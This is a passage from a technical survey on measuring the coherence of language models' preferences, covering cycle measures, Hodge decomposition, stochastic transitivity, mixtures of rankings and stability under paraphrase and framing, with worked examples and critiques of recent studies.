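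Its weakness is that reversing one arrow can raise it from 0% to 100%. If ten outcomes follow a perfect ranking except that the last beats the first, every outcome lies on a cycle, even though 44 of the 45 answers fit the ranking.

Ties can have the same effect. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to compare responses to open-ended instructions in both orders. When the two answers conflicted, it recorded a tie as a pair of arrows, one in each direction. It reports that 67.96% of responses judged by Qwen2.5-Max were in non-transitive components. But suppose a model ranks ten responses perfectly, except that position bias decides each comparison between neighbours in the ranking. The double arrows between neighbours then form a path from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so the measure gives 100% even though there is no cycle of strict preferences. The 67.96% therefore can't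 be compared with the cycle rates from other studies.

Yu and colleagues also used the components to clean training data. Within each component, they ranked the responses by number of wins and removed the comparisons that contradicted the ranking, which left about 80% of the data. A model trained on the cleaned data had 50.50% of responses in non-transitive components, compared with 64.28% for a model trained on all the data, and its agreement with people was 0.6 points higher.

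Another approach is to count the fewest arrows that would have to be reversed to remove every cycle:

S = the smallest number, over all possible rankings, of arrows that point against the ranking

Statisticians call this the Slater index, and computer scientists call those arrows a minimum feedback arc set. The index is 1 for the square, the five outcomes and the ten outcomes, which is 25%, 10% and 2% of their arrows, respectively. The share can't exceed 50%, because if a ranking contradicts more than half the arrows, its reverse contradicts fewer than half.

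The index is easy to interpret, but it treats a majority of 11 to 9 the same as one of 20 to 0 unless the researcher weights the arrows. It also doesn't identify which answer is wrong. In the square, reversing any one of the four arrows removes the cycle, and each choice gives a different ranking. The index is also hard to compute in general. Ten outcomes have about 3.6 million rankings, and for hundreds of outcomes researchers usually have to accept an approximation.

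The table gives each measure for the three examples.

| Measure | Square without diagonals | Five outcomes | Ten outcomes, last beats first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triads | No complete triads | 2 of 10 | 8 of 120 |
| Coefficient of consistence | Undefined | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Four-item subsets without a cycle | 0 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 182 of 210 |
| Outcomes in components of three or more | 100% | 80% | 100% |
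| Fewest arrows to reverse | 1 of 4 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 45 |

### Inconsistency in the sizes of preferences

All these measures use only the directions of the arrows. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, work with strengths instead. Let X(x, y) be the strength of the preference for x over y, with X(y, x) = −X(x, y). The log-odds of the choice probability are a natural scale, because under a Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference between two scores. The Hodge decomposition splits the strengths into three parts:

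X = gradient + curl + harmonic

The gradient part is the best fit to the data that a single set of scores can give. Researchers find the scores s by least squares, minimising the sum of [X(x, y) − (s(x) − s(y))]² over the pairs they asked about. The curl part contains the inconsistency within triads. For a triad A, B and C, this inconsistency is X(A, B) + X(B, C) + X(C, A), which is zero when scores fit the three pairs exactly. The harmonic part contains inconsistency that appears only around longer loops.

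In the earlier example, a model picked the horse over the kayak in 65% of runs and the kayak over the $10 in 90%. If it picks the horse over the $10 in 95%, the sum around the triad is 0.62 + 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.13, close to zero. If it picks the horse over the $10 in only 60%, the sum is 0.62 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.41. There is still no cycle, but 36% of the total sum of squares is now in the curl part. The best-fitting scores are 1.39 for the kayak, 1.21 for the horse and 0 for the $10, so they rank the kayak above the horse even though the model usually picks the horse over the kayak. With 20 runs per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 1, so 2.41 is probably more than noise.

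The square has no complete triads, and if its four preferences are equally strong, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so everything is harmonic. Jiang and colleagues give a larger example with six items, in which every complete triad is consistent but the loop around all six is not. When researchers compare every pair, the harmonic part is always zero. To prove this, suppose every triad sums to zero, pick any item r, and give each item x the score s(x) = X(x, r). Then X(x, y) = X(x, r) + X(r, y) = s(x) − s(y), so the scores fit every pair. The chord argument is the counterpart of this proof for strengths.

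The split can also show which comparisons to trust. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl part with a small harmonic part usually means that the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the broad order is sound. For a language model, this could mean trusting its preference for ending a war over receiving a kayak, but not its exact ranking of 20 household goods.

However, the result depends on the scale. If a researcher records every win as +1 and every loss as −1, even a perfectly transitive triad sums to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For a perfect ranking of many items, about a third of the sum of squares then falls in the curl part. Pokharel and colleagues' claim that a tournament with ζ near 1 has negligible curl is therefore wrong for such data. Log-odds avoid the problem but are infinite when every run agrees, as happened on 74% of Autenrieth's pairs. For that dataset, the size of each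 part would depend heavily on how the researcher handled unanimous pairs.

### Cycles in budget choices

Economists also look for cycles in spending. If someone buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, they have revealed a preference for the first. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids two bundles from each being revealed preferred to the other. The strong and generalised axioms forbid cycles of any length. This matters because the chord argument often fails here, since two bundles may never have been affordable at the same time, leaving neither revealed preferred to the other. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of goods can explain it. His efficiency index measures how badly a set of purchases fails. Suppose a model has $100 to spend and buys ten apples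 at $10 each when pears cost $9.50. Later it buys ten pears at $10 each when apples cost $9. Buying the other bundle would have saved $5 the first time and $10 the second. The index is the largest fraction e such that the cycles disappear if we count a bundle as affordable only when it costs less than e times the amount spent. Here it is 0.95, because ignoring savings of up to 5% removes the first revealed preference, which breaks the cycle. Unlike a count of cycles, the index distinguishes trivial violations from expensive ones. But it reflects only the worst violation, and a model can score 1 just because the budgets left little room for contradictions.

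### Comparing cycle counts with a null model

Even a respondent with perfectly stable scores produces cycles if its answers are noisy. Suppose it picks x over y with probability 0.7 and y over z with probability 0.7. Bradley-Terry then gives 0.845 for x over z. If the researcher asks about each pair once, the answers form a cycle with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 = 0.15

If the first two probabilities are 0.9 instead, the chance of a cycle is 2%. A cycle rate of 10% could therefore be bad for a set of easy pairs and good for a set of close ones, and comparing it with the 25% expected from coin flips doesn't show which it is.

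Jee and Shaw (August 2026) deal with this by simulating their own film experiment. They collected 20,000 forced choices about the 200 films from each of eight models, all of which preferred critically acclaimed films to commercial hits. To check whether the answers were coherent enough to rank the films, they counted the cycles among all triads whose three pairs had been compared. They then repeated the count on two kinds of simulated data with the same pairs and the same number of comparisons per pair. One simulation flipped a fair coin for every answer, and the other drew answers from the Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the model's choices.

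| Source of answers | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25.0% |
| Bradley-Terry scores with random noise | 16.1–19.9%, depending on the model |
| The eight language models | 3.8–12.7% |

Each of the eight models had fewer cycles than both of its simulations. The 12.7% in the film study is well above the rates below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found, but the film study concentrated on close pairs and usually asked about each pair only a few times. Under those conditions, noise around a perfect ranking would have produced even more cycles. The simulations account for both conditions, unlike a fixed benchmark of 25%.

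Jee and Shaw conclude that the answers were more coherent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and they found the same pattern for stochastic transitivity. The result rules out far more cycles than noise would produce. It doesn't show that a single set of scores describes the preferences well, because preferences can form few cycles and still be inconsistent in size, as in the horse and kayak example. The fitted scores predicted between 68.9% and 83.0% of held-out answers, which Jee and Shaw estimate is 82–90% of the best accuracy possible given how consistently each model responded.

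The count also covers only triads. There are 19,900 pairs of films, and many never came up because the 20,000 comparisons were concentrated on close pairs. Four films compared in a ring, with neither opposite pair compared, could therefore form a cycle that the study didn't count. A researcher could use the same simulations to study longer cycles by computing the share of films in strongly connected components, or the fewest arrows that must be reversed to remove every cycle, for both the real and the simulated answers. The simulated answers would also give a baseline for measures that have no simple chance level when pairs are missing.

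## Telling random noise from several competing rankings

The usual explanation for a cycle is random noise around a single ranking, and such a cycle should disappear when the comparisons are repeated enough times. But a cycle can also persist because a model switches between several rankings, each of them transitive. A single set of scores would then average conflicting rankings and might not match any of them.

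### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Transitivity applies to preferences, while researchers observe choice probabilities, so they need a version of it for probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if p(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and p(y over z) ≥ 1/2, then p(x over z) ≥ 1/2

Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires p(x over z) to be at least as high as the larger of p(x over y) and p(y over z). If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 60% of the time, the weak form requires it to pick x over z at least 50% of the time, and the strong form at least 70%.

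A Bradley-Terry model satisfies both forms because its choice probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores and rise with that gap. If x scores above y and y above z, the gap between x and z is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so p(x over z) is at least as high as both p(x over y) and p(y over z). The same argument works for any model that adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option's score.

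Both conditions concern the true probabilities, so observed shares can violate them by chance, most often when the true probabilities are near one half. If a model is indifferent between three options, there is a 25% chance of a cycle, and more runs don't reduce it.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example of a cycle that isn't due to chance. A professor meets her student at the closest of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over many meetings, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle that more observations would only confirm, although her preferences are transitive on each day.

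However, a respondent with truly cyclic preferences who picks the wrong option a third of the time would produce the same three probabilities. Choice probabilities alone therefore can't always show whether a respondent has several rankings or none.

A model can switch between rankings without producing a cycle, and a cycle count would then miss the switching. Suppose a model follows ABC 60% of the time and CAB 40% of the time, without any noise. It always picks A over B, and it picks B over C and A over C 60% of the time. The majority choices match ABC because the more common of two noiseless rankings determines the majority choice on every pair where they disagree. But the strong form of stochastic transitivity fails, since it requires the model to pick A over C every time.

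Mixtures of rankings can't explain every pattern either. If a respondent picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, at most 10% of its rankings put B above A and at most 10% put C above B. At least 80% must therefore put A above C. A respondent who picks A over C only 70% of the time satisfies the weak form, but no mixture of rankings can produce its choices. In general, a mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality:

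p(x over y) + p(y over z) − p(x over z) ≤ 1

For up to five options, some mixture fits whenever every triad meets this condition. Larger sets need further conditions.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 sets of choices from groups of people, many from experiments designed to provoke cycles. Twelve sets fell outside what a mixture allows, but only four did so by a statistically significant amount, about as many as chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken changing preferences for intransitive ones.

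A good fit to a mixture of rankings can also be a sign of noise. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested 20 open-weight models on choices between gambles. When they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the average number of choice sets that fit a mixture rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. The fit improved without the preferences becoming more coherent, because higher temperatures push every choice toward 50/50, and 50/50 choices fit a mixture that gives equal weight to every ranking.

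Some of the cycles in their gambles may also come from a single intransitive rule. Suppose a model chooses between a 7/24 chance of $5.00, a 9/24 chance of $4.50 and an 11/24 chance of $4.00, two at a time. If it takes the larger prize when the chances are similar and the higher chance when they differ more, it will prefer $5.00 to $4.50, $4.50 to $4.00, and $4.00 to $5.00. Among 6,000 triads, Song and colleagues found 222 cycles in the direction this rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. About a quarter of the 222 came from one model, Qwen 3 30B, so the rule may describe only some of the models.

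### A test on seven models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models often switch between rankings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine experiment), the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. In each task, every model compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders and under four prompts, which varied in wording and in whether they told the model to play a role, such as a comedian. Random letters labelled the options.

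To measure violations of the strong form, they sort the items by their average win rate, known as the Borda count. For each triad i, j, k in that order, the deficit is

max(0, max[p(i over j), p(j over k)] − p(i over k))

If the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the deficit is 0.2. The test statistic is the average deficit over all triads.

Noise alone produces some deficit, so the test estimates how much to expect from a single ranking. It fits a curve that predicts the choice probability for each pair from the gap between the two items' Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls when the gap grows. The test then simulates 1,000 datasets from the curve, with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real data, and counts how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the real one.

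On the pooled data, the test rejected a single ranking in nearly all cases. Pooling could cause this if a model's ranking depends on the prompt or the order of the options, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. They report these results for 27 of the 28 pairings of model and task, and all were significant at the 5% level. The excess over the simulated deficit varied widely. Its median across the eight conditions was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where a single ranking is nearly perfect in practice.

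Next, they fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Each component k has a weight w, its own scores s, and a probability a of flipping a coin instead of following the scores:

p(x over y) = Σ w_k [ a_k/2 + (1 − a_k) / (1 + e^−[s_k(x) − s_k(y)]) ]

The fit allows up to five components. Their effective number is exp(−Σ w_k ln w_k), where w_k is the weight of component k, so a component with a small weight counts as less than one. Two components with equal weights give 2.0, and weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

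| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

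In the four cases marked with an asterisk, the fitting algorithm failed at least one convergence check, so those numbers are unreliable. The highest numbers, 4.89 and 4.86, may also be unreliable because they are close to the maximum the fit allows, and on simulated data the method recovered the true components less accurately when there were five of them.

The Moral Machine also has human data, which are a useful check because they come from many people with different views. The fit to these data had three components. One, with 59% of the weight, mostly protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the first human one (a rank correlation of 0.68). Gemma 3 12B's components were harder to interpret. One of them protected pregnant women but sacrificed a child in a stroller.

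Adding components always helps to fit existing data, so Chawla and colleagues also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. They attribute the small gains to the models having close to one component on those two tasks, but their table lists 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes and 4.86 for OLMo 3 on city populations. In those cases, the number of components seems to be a poor guide to the gain in prediction.

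### One ranking with uneven uncertainty

Failing the test justifies rejecting a single ranking only if the noise is independent and equally large for every item. Chawla and colleagues state this assumption, but they also say the test covers the Thurstone model used by Mazeika and colleagues. That model gives each outcome its own variance, and when the variances differ, it can violate the strong form of stochastic transitivity.

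Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3. The Thurstone formula gives

p(A over B) = Φ(1 / √0.02) ≈ 1.00
p(B over C) = Φ(0.1 / √9.01) ≈ 0.51
p(A over C) = Φ(1.1 / √9.01) ≈ 0.64

The strong form requires A to beat C nearly every time, but A does so only 64% of the time because the respondent is very unsure about C. The means still give a single ranking, ABC, and the weak form holds.

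Adding a fourth option with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average deficit of 0.089, without any sampling error. This is close to the largest excess in the study. Four options are too few for a direct comparison with 50, but the example shows that unequal uncertainty can produce large deficits. (With only A, B and C, the deficit would be zero, because C has a higher Borda count than B and the formula then checks the triad in the order A, C, B. The measure can therefore miss violations too.)

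The same respondent can also be described as having several rankings. Each time the respondent answers, the Thurstone model draws a utility for every option, and those utilities determine an order. In this example the order is ABC 51% of the time, CAB 36% and ACB 13%. A mixture of those three noiseless rankings gives exactly the same choice probabilities as one ranking with an uncertain C. The choices therefore can't show which description is right, but the two can be compared on simplicity and on how well they predict new choices. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single Bradley-Terry models, with and without coin flips. A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each item would be a stronger competitor, and it needs two numbers per item, compared with five for a five-component mixture.

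Chawla and colleagues' results contain some evidence that several rankings don't fully explain the violations. In eight of the 28 cases, the fit found a single component even though the test had rejected a single ranking. One of these, OLMo 3 on half-lives, had the fifth-largest excess in the study. Either the fit missed some rankings or something else caused the violations, such as unequal uncertainty or noise correlated between items. They acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from several rankings.

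The factual tasks raise a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 14B had about three components on city populations. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked Denver third of the 50 cities, while the largest component ranked it 41st. This seems more likely to reflect uncertainty about Denver, like that of the respondent who is unsure about C, than several systems of belief about the size of cities.

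Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and reserve "value pluralism" for jokes and moral choices. But the mixture model is the same in both cases, and only the subject of the questions justifies the different names. It is better to separate the two by which items change rank between components. If only a few do, the model is probably unsure about those items, whereas a second ranking is more plausible if many items move together in a way that makes sense, as in the human data, where preferences switch from protecting children to protecting executives.

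The components might also reflect differences between the prompts. The test for a single ranking was repeated within each prompt and order, but the mixture was fitted to choices pooled across all of them. If a model's humour preferences change when it is given the role of a comedian, the pooled data would contain two rankings even if the model never switched between them under a fixed prompt. Fitting the mixture separately for each prompt would show whether the same components appear in each one.

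### Do models rank seven moral principles?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoid sampling error by directly reading the probability the model gives each answer as its first word, instead of estimating it from repeated runs. This requires turning reasoning off, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick on violations of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In each question, a model chose the worse of two acts, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam. They took the acts from an existing collection, sorted them into six levels of severity, and showed each pair in both orders. Five models, six levels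 and two orders give 60 sets of probabilities, each with one probability for each of the 21 pairs of principles.

They checked each set against three models of choice:

| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, which the model follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings that reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

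The 50% requirement is weak stochastic transitivity. If the direction of each preference were random, only 0.24% of sets would meet it, so the 60% that met it is far more than chance would produce. GPT-5.2 met the 50% requirement in 10 of its 12 sets and accounted for six of the eight sets that met the 90% requirement.

But in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking or the triads that violated transitivity. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other, and most of the other principles reversed too. Strong position bias could produce this, since a model that always picks the first option can appear perfectly transitive, and swapping the options reverses its ranking. Meeting the 50% requirement in a single order is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks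 moral principles.

For the mixture requirement, Wasson and colleagues checked by computer whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce a set. Few sets passed, so they see little evidence that models sample from several rankings. This seems to conflict with the work of Chawla and colleagues, whose model is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Every such mixture is also a mixture of rankings, so a set that fails the test can't fit their model exactly either.

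However, the test is very strict when a model is nearly certain. Suppose a model picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 95% of the time. Few people would call this incoherent, but no mixture fits, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. At least two of the eight sets that met the 90% requirement failed the mixture test. The result also depends on how much numerical error the test allows, and the preprint leaves that value blank. Reporting how far each set lies from the nearest mixture would be more informative than counting failures. Chawla and colleagues test only whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single ranking, which can be true even if neither fits exactly.

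Averaging made the models look much more coherent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, four of the five models met both the 50% and mixture requirements, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least serious. Gemini met the mixture requirement after averaging even though none of its 12 separate sets did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set, while for GPT-5.2 it matched two of the 12.

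An average of sets that each fit a mixture must fit one too, because it just combines their rankings. Averaging can therefore create a fit to a mixture but never remove one. It can both create and remove weak stochastic transitivity. For example, suppose two conditions give these probabilities:

| | p(x over y) | p(y over z) | p(x over z) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | xyz |
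| Condition 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | yzx |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

The averaged choices form a cycle even though each condition has a clear ranking. Researchers should therefore test each prompt and option order separately before pooling the choices.

Asking related questions in the same conversation could help to show whether a model switches between rankings. Suppose a model behaves like the professor and chooses one of her three rankings at random. Its answers to the three pairs will form a cycle a third of the time if it chooses again for every question, but never within a conversation if it keeps the same ranking throughout. A respondent with cyclic preferences that errs a third of the time would produce cycles at the same rate whether the questions were asked in one conversation or in separate ones.

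In a related experiment, Song and colleagues showed 12 models their ten most recent choices before each new question. The average number of sets that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fit a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. We would expect both numbers to rise if the models settled on one ranking and kept to it. But the record of earlier choices may have confused the models, since none had more than 27 billion parameters and some had not been trained to follow instructions.

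## Testing stability under paraphrase and across framings

A model's ranking can change between prompts because of a difference that matters or because of one that shouldn't. The mildest change is a paraphrase, which keeps both the meaning and the emphasis, such as replacing "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?" A change of framing keeps the facts but alters the emphasis or the description. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Told that one programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Only 22% of another group chose it when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

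Researchers can test whether a language model's preferences are stable across paraphrases and framings by asking it each version of a question many times. They can then subtract the noise floor, which is how much the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same.

### From variants to excess flips

The test starts with several variants of each question, since any single wording may be odd. Researchers usually have another language model write the variants. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B to write five paraphrases per question. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) translated each text into another language and back.

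Someone has to check that the variants keep the original meaning, preferably before seeing the model's answers, because a researcher who knows which variants changed the answer may be tempted to reject those. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, read all the English paraphrases that GPT-4 had written for them. They removed 3 of the 657 on controversial topics. One problem was that asking whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship isn't quite the same as asking whether doing so is its responsibility.

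Next, the researcher asks every version the same number of times, in both orders, and also repeats the original to measure the noise floor. Suppose the model picks x with probability p under the original wording and q under the variant. Two single answers, one from each version, disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two noise floors, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), leaves

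excess disagreement = (p − q)²

For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the answers disagree 44% of the time. The floors are 32% and 48%, with an average of 40%, so the excess is 4 percentage points, or 0.2². A researcher who subtracted only the floor of the original would get 12 points, three times the correct figure. Comparing single answers is also an insensitive test, because a shift of 20 points in the choice probability adds only 4 points of disagreement. Majority verdicts over many runs respond more strongly. Their noise floor comes from comparing two separate batches of runs with the same wording.

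The last step is to compare framings with paraphrases, because a new framing changes a question's wording as well as its emphasis. Suppose 12% of verdicts change between batches of the same question, 15% change under paraphrase, and 30% change under a new framing. Then rewording adds 3 percentage points and emphasis adds another 15. If we compared the new framing only with exact repeats, we would attribute all 18 points to emphasis, including the 3 that come from rewording.

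Recording the direction of the changes also helps distinguish framing effects from noise, because noise moves choices both ways, while a framing that favours x should move them mostly toward x. If the researcher frames each pair once in favour of x and once in favour of y, the difference in the probability of choosing x measures the effect of the framing without relying on flips.

### Flips, kappa, distances and correlations

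The flip rate is the simplest measure:

flip rate = (number of pairs with a different winner in the two versions) / (number of pairs)

Papers define a flip in different ways. Du and colleagues count a question as flipped if the answer changes at any point in ten repeats of the same prompt. If a model picks one of two options 95% of the time on every question, about 40% of questions will count as flipped, although two single answers to the same question will disagree only 9.5% of the time.

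Their results also show why measuring repeatability can't replace measuring stability under rewording. They gave four small models a 40-item questionnaire about values with a six-point answer scale. Mistral 7B never changed its answer over ten repeats of the same question, whether in its original wording or a paraphrase. But it kept only 20.51% of its original answers after minor changes to the prompt. Choosing among the six answers uniformly at random would keep about 17%.

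Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, builds this comparison with chance into the score:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between two versions, and p_e is the agreement expected from unrelated answers with the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If the six answers are equally common, Mistral's 20.51% agreement gives a kappa of 0.05.

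Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions in two wordings and flips on 10 of them. If it answers yes half the time, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If it answers yes 90% of the time, p_e is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.44, because two sets of mostly yes answers would agree on most questions by chance. In a forced choice between outcomes, the choice of which outcome to call x is arbitrary. With random labels, p_e is about 0.50, so kappa is about one minus twice the flip rate and adds no information beyond it. Kappa also doesn't subtract the noise floor, which requires the kappa between exact repeats as well.

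Flip rates and kappa depend only on which option wins. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the full distributions of answers. If P and Q are the distributions under the two versions, and M is their average, then

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If rewording lowers a choice probability from 0.55 to 0.45, the winner changes but the divergence is only 0.007. If it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the winner stays the same and the divergence is 0.091, about 13 times as large. This measure has a noise floor too. With ten runs per version and a true probability of one half in both, the average divergence is about 0.04, which would hide the smaller of these two shifts.

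Published distances are often not comparable. For more than two versions, Moore and colleagues find a central distribution and average the distances to it. They print the formula above and give about 0.46 as the score for a complete reversal between two answers. The printed formula gives 0.31. Using natural logarithms and then taking the square root gives 0.46. Hwang and colleagues use the sum of the absolute differences in probability in one place and half that sum in another. They describe their threshold of 0.3 for a large shift as 30 percentage points. But some of their standard deviations exceed 0.5, which is impossible with the half sum, so the threshold probably corresponds to 15 points.

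Studies that fit utility models usually report the correlation between the scores from two versions of the prompt. This summarises hundreds of outcomes in one number, but it isn't affected by changes in scale. If a rewording halves every gap between scores, the correlation is still 1. With every σ set to 1, though, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring of two outcomes that were originally two points apart falls from 92% to 76%.

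### A high correlation with every close pair reversed

Correlation is also insensitive to reversals between outcomes with similar scores. The table gives invented scores for eight outcomes under two wordings.

| Outcome | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| A war ends | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Malaria is eradicated | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| A museum opens | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A library opens | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| You lose a hat | −0.9 | −1.1 |
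| You lose an umbrella | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| A flood destroys a village | −2.9 | −3.1 |
| A fire destroys a village | −3.1 | −2.9 |

The correlation is 0.996. All four close pairs reversed, so the flip rate is 4 of 28, or 14%. None of the other 24 pairs changed, because their scores are at least 1.8 apart.

Each reversal is small. With a gap of 0.2, the model picks the higher outcome 56% of the time, and the rewording lowers that to 44%. Whether this matters depends on how someone uses the scores. It is safe to claim that the model prefers peace to a museum, but not that it prefers museums to libraries, even though both claims come from the same scores with the same correlation.

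Many preferences can reverse between two versions of a question even when the scores are highly correlated. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of pairs that reverse is arccos(r)/π. This is 4.5% for a correlation of 0.99, 10% for 0.95 and 14% for 0.90. At 0.95, among the fifth of pairs whose scores are closest under one version, 35% reverse, and these make up about 70% of all reversals. Adding extreme outcomes can also raise the correlation, because a model will rank nuclear war below losing a hat under any wording. Claims about similar outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, therefore need a correlation computed on those outcomes alone.

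### Questions that should reverse the answer

A model that ignores the question passes every paraphrase test. For example, a model that always names the outcome that mentions the most people will do so whether it is asked which outcome is preferable, worse or longer. Negated questions can reveal this, because a model that picks x when asked which outcome it prefers should pick y when asked which is worse.

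Even a perfect respondent won't reverse its answer every time because, as with swap consistency, noise limits the score. The highest score to expect is the rate at which the model gives the same answer when the exact question is repeated.

Position bias can produce any score, depending on how the test orders the options. Suppose a model always answers A, whether it is asked which option is preferable or which is worse. If x comes first in both questions, the model names x both times and scores 0%. If the researcher swaps the options along with the question, the model names x as preferable and y as worse, and scores 100%. The score is 50%, the same as for random guessing, only when every question appears in both orders.

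Negation can also separate a preference from a tendency to name an outcome whatever the question. Suppose a model picks x 90% of the time when asked which outcome it prefers, and 40% of the time when asked which is worse. The log-odds of naming x are 2.20 and −0.41. If the preference changes sign between the questions and the tendency to name x doesn't, the preference is half the difference between the log-odds, 1.30, and the tendency is half their sum, 0.90. The corrected probability of choosing x is 0.79, compared with the observed 0.90. Buchanan and Foster's correction for position bias works the same way.

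As Liu and colleagues found with summaries, small models often fail to reverse their choice when the question is negated. When the options are outcomes, this failure could mean that the model has no stable preference or that it misread the word "worse". Pairs with an obvious answer, such as gaining $10 or gaining $1,000, help distinguish these explanations. "Worse" also sounds strange when both options are good, but asking "Which would you give up?" instead introduces a new framing by turning the choice into a loss. Researchers can try two or three negated versions to see whether the result depends on one of them.

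### Surface wording and format

Changes in surface wording, such as punctuation or synonyms, are the clearest case of changes that should not affect stable values. In 2024 it was unclear whether models could pass even this test. Moore and colleagues gave models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, about 8,000 questions, counting paraphrases and translations. The questions covered more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

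"Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?" (Moore et al., 2024) reports that large models were about as consistent as the study's 165 human participants, or more so. This held across paraphrases, translations and related questions on one topic, and between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

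However, this way of comparing models with people favours the models. Moore and colleagues treated the models' answers as probabilities and the participants' answers as single choices. A person who changes from yes to no gets the largest possible distance, while a model that moves from 55% yes to 45% yes gets almost none. A model that gave every question a 50/50 answer would score as perfectly consistent. This may help explain why base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants, scored as more consistent than the finished versions.

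Mazeika and colleagues moved the test from survey answers to fitted scores. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they:

- translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages
- changed capital letters, punctuation, spacing and spelling
- reworded the question
- replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue
- placed the questions inside long software-engineering logs.
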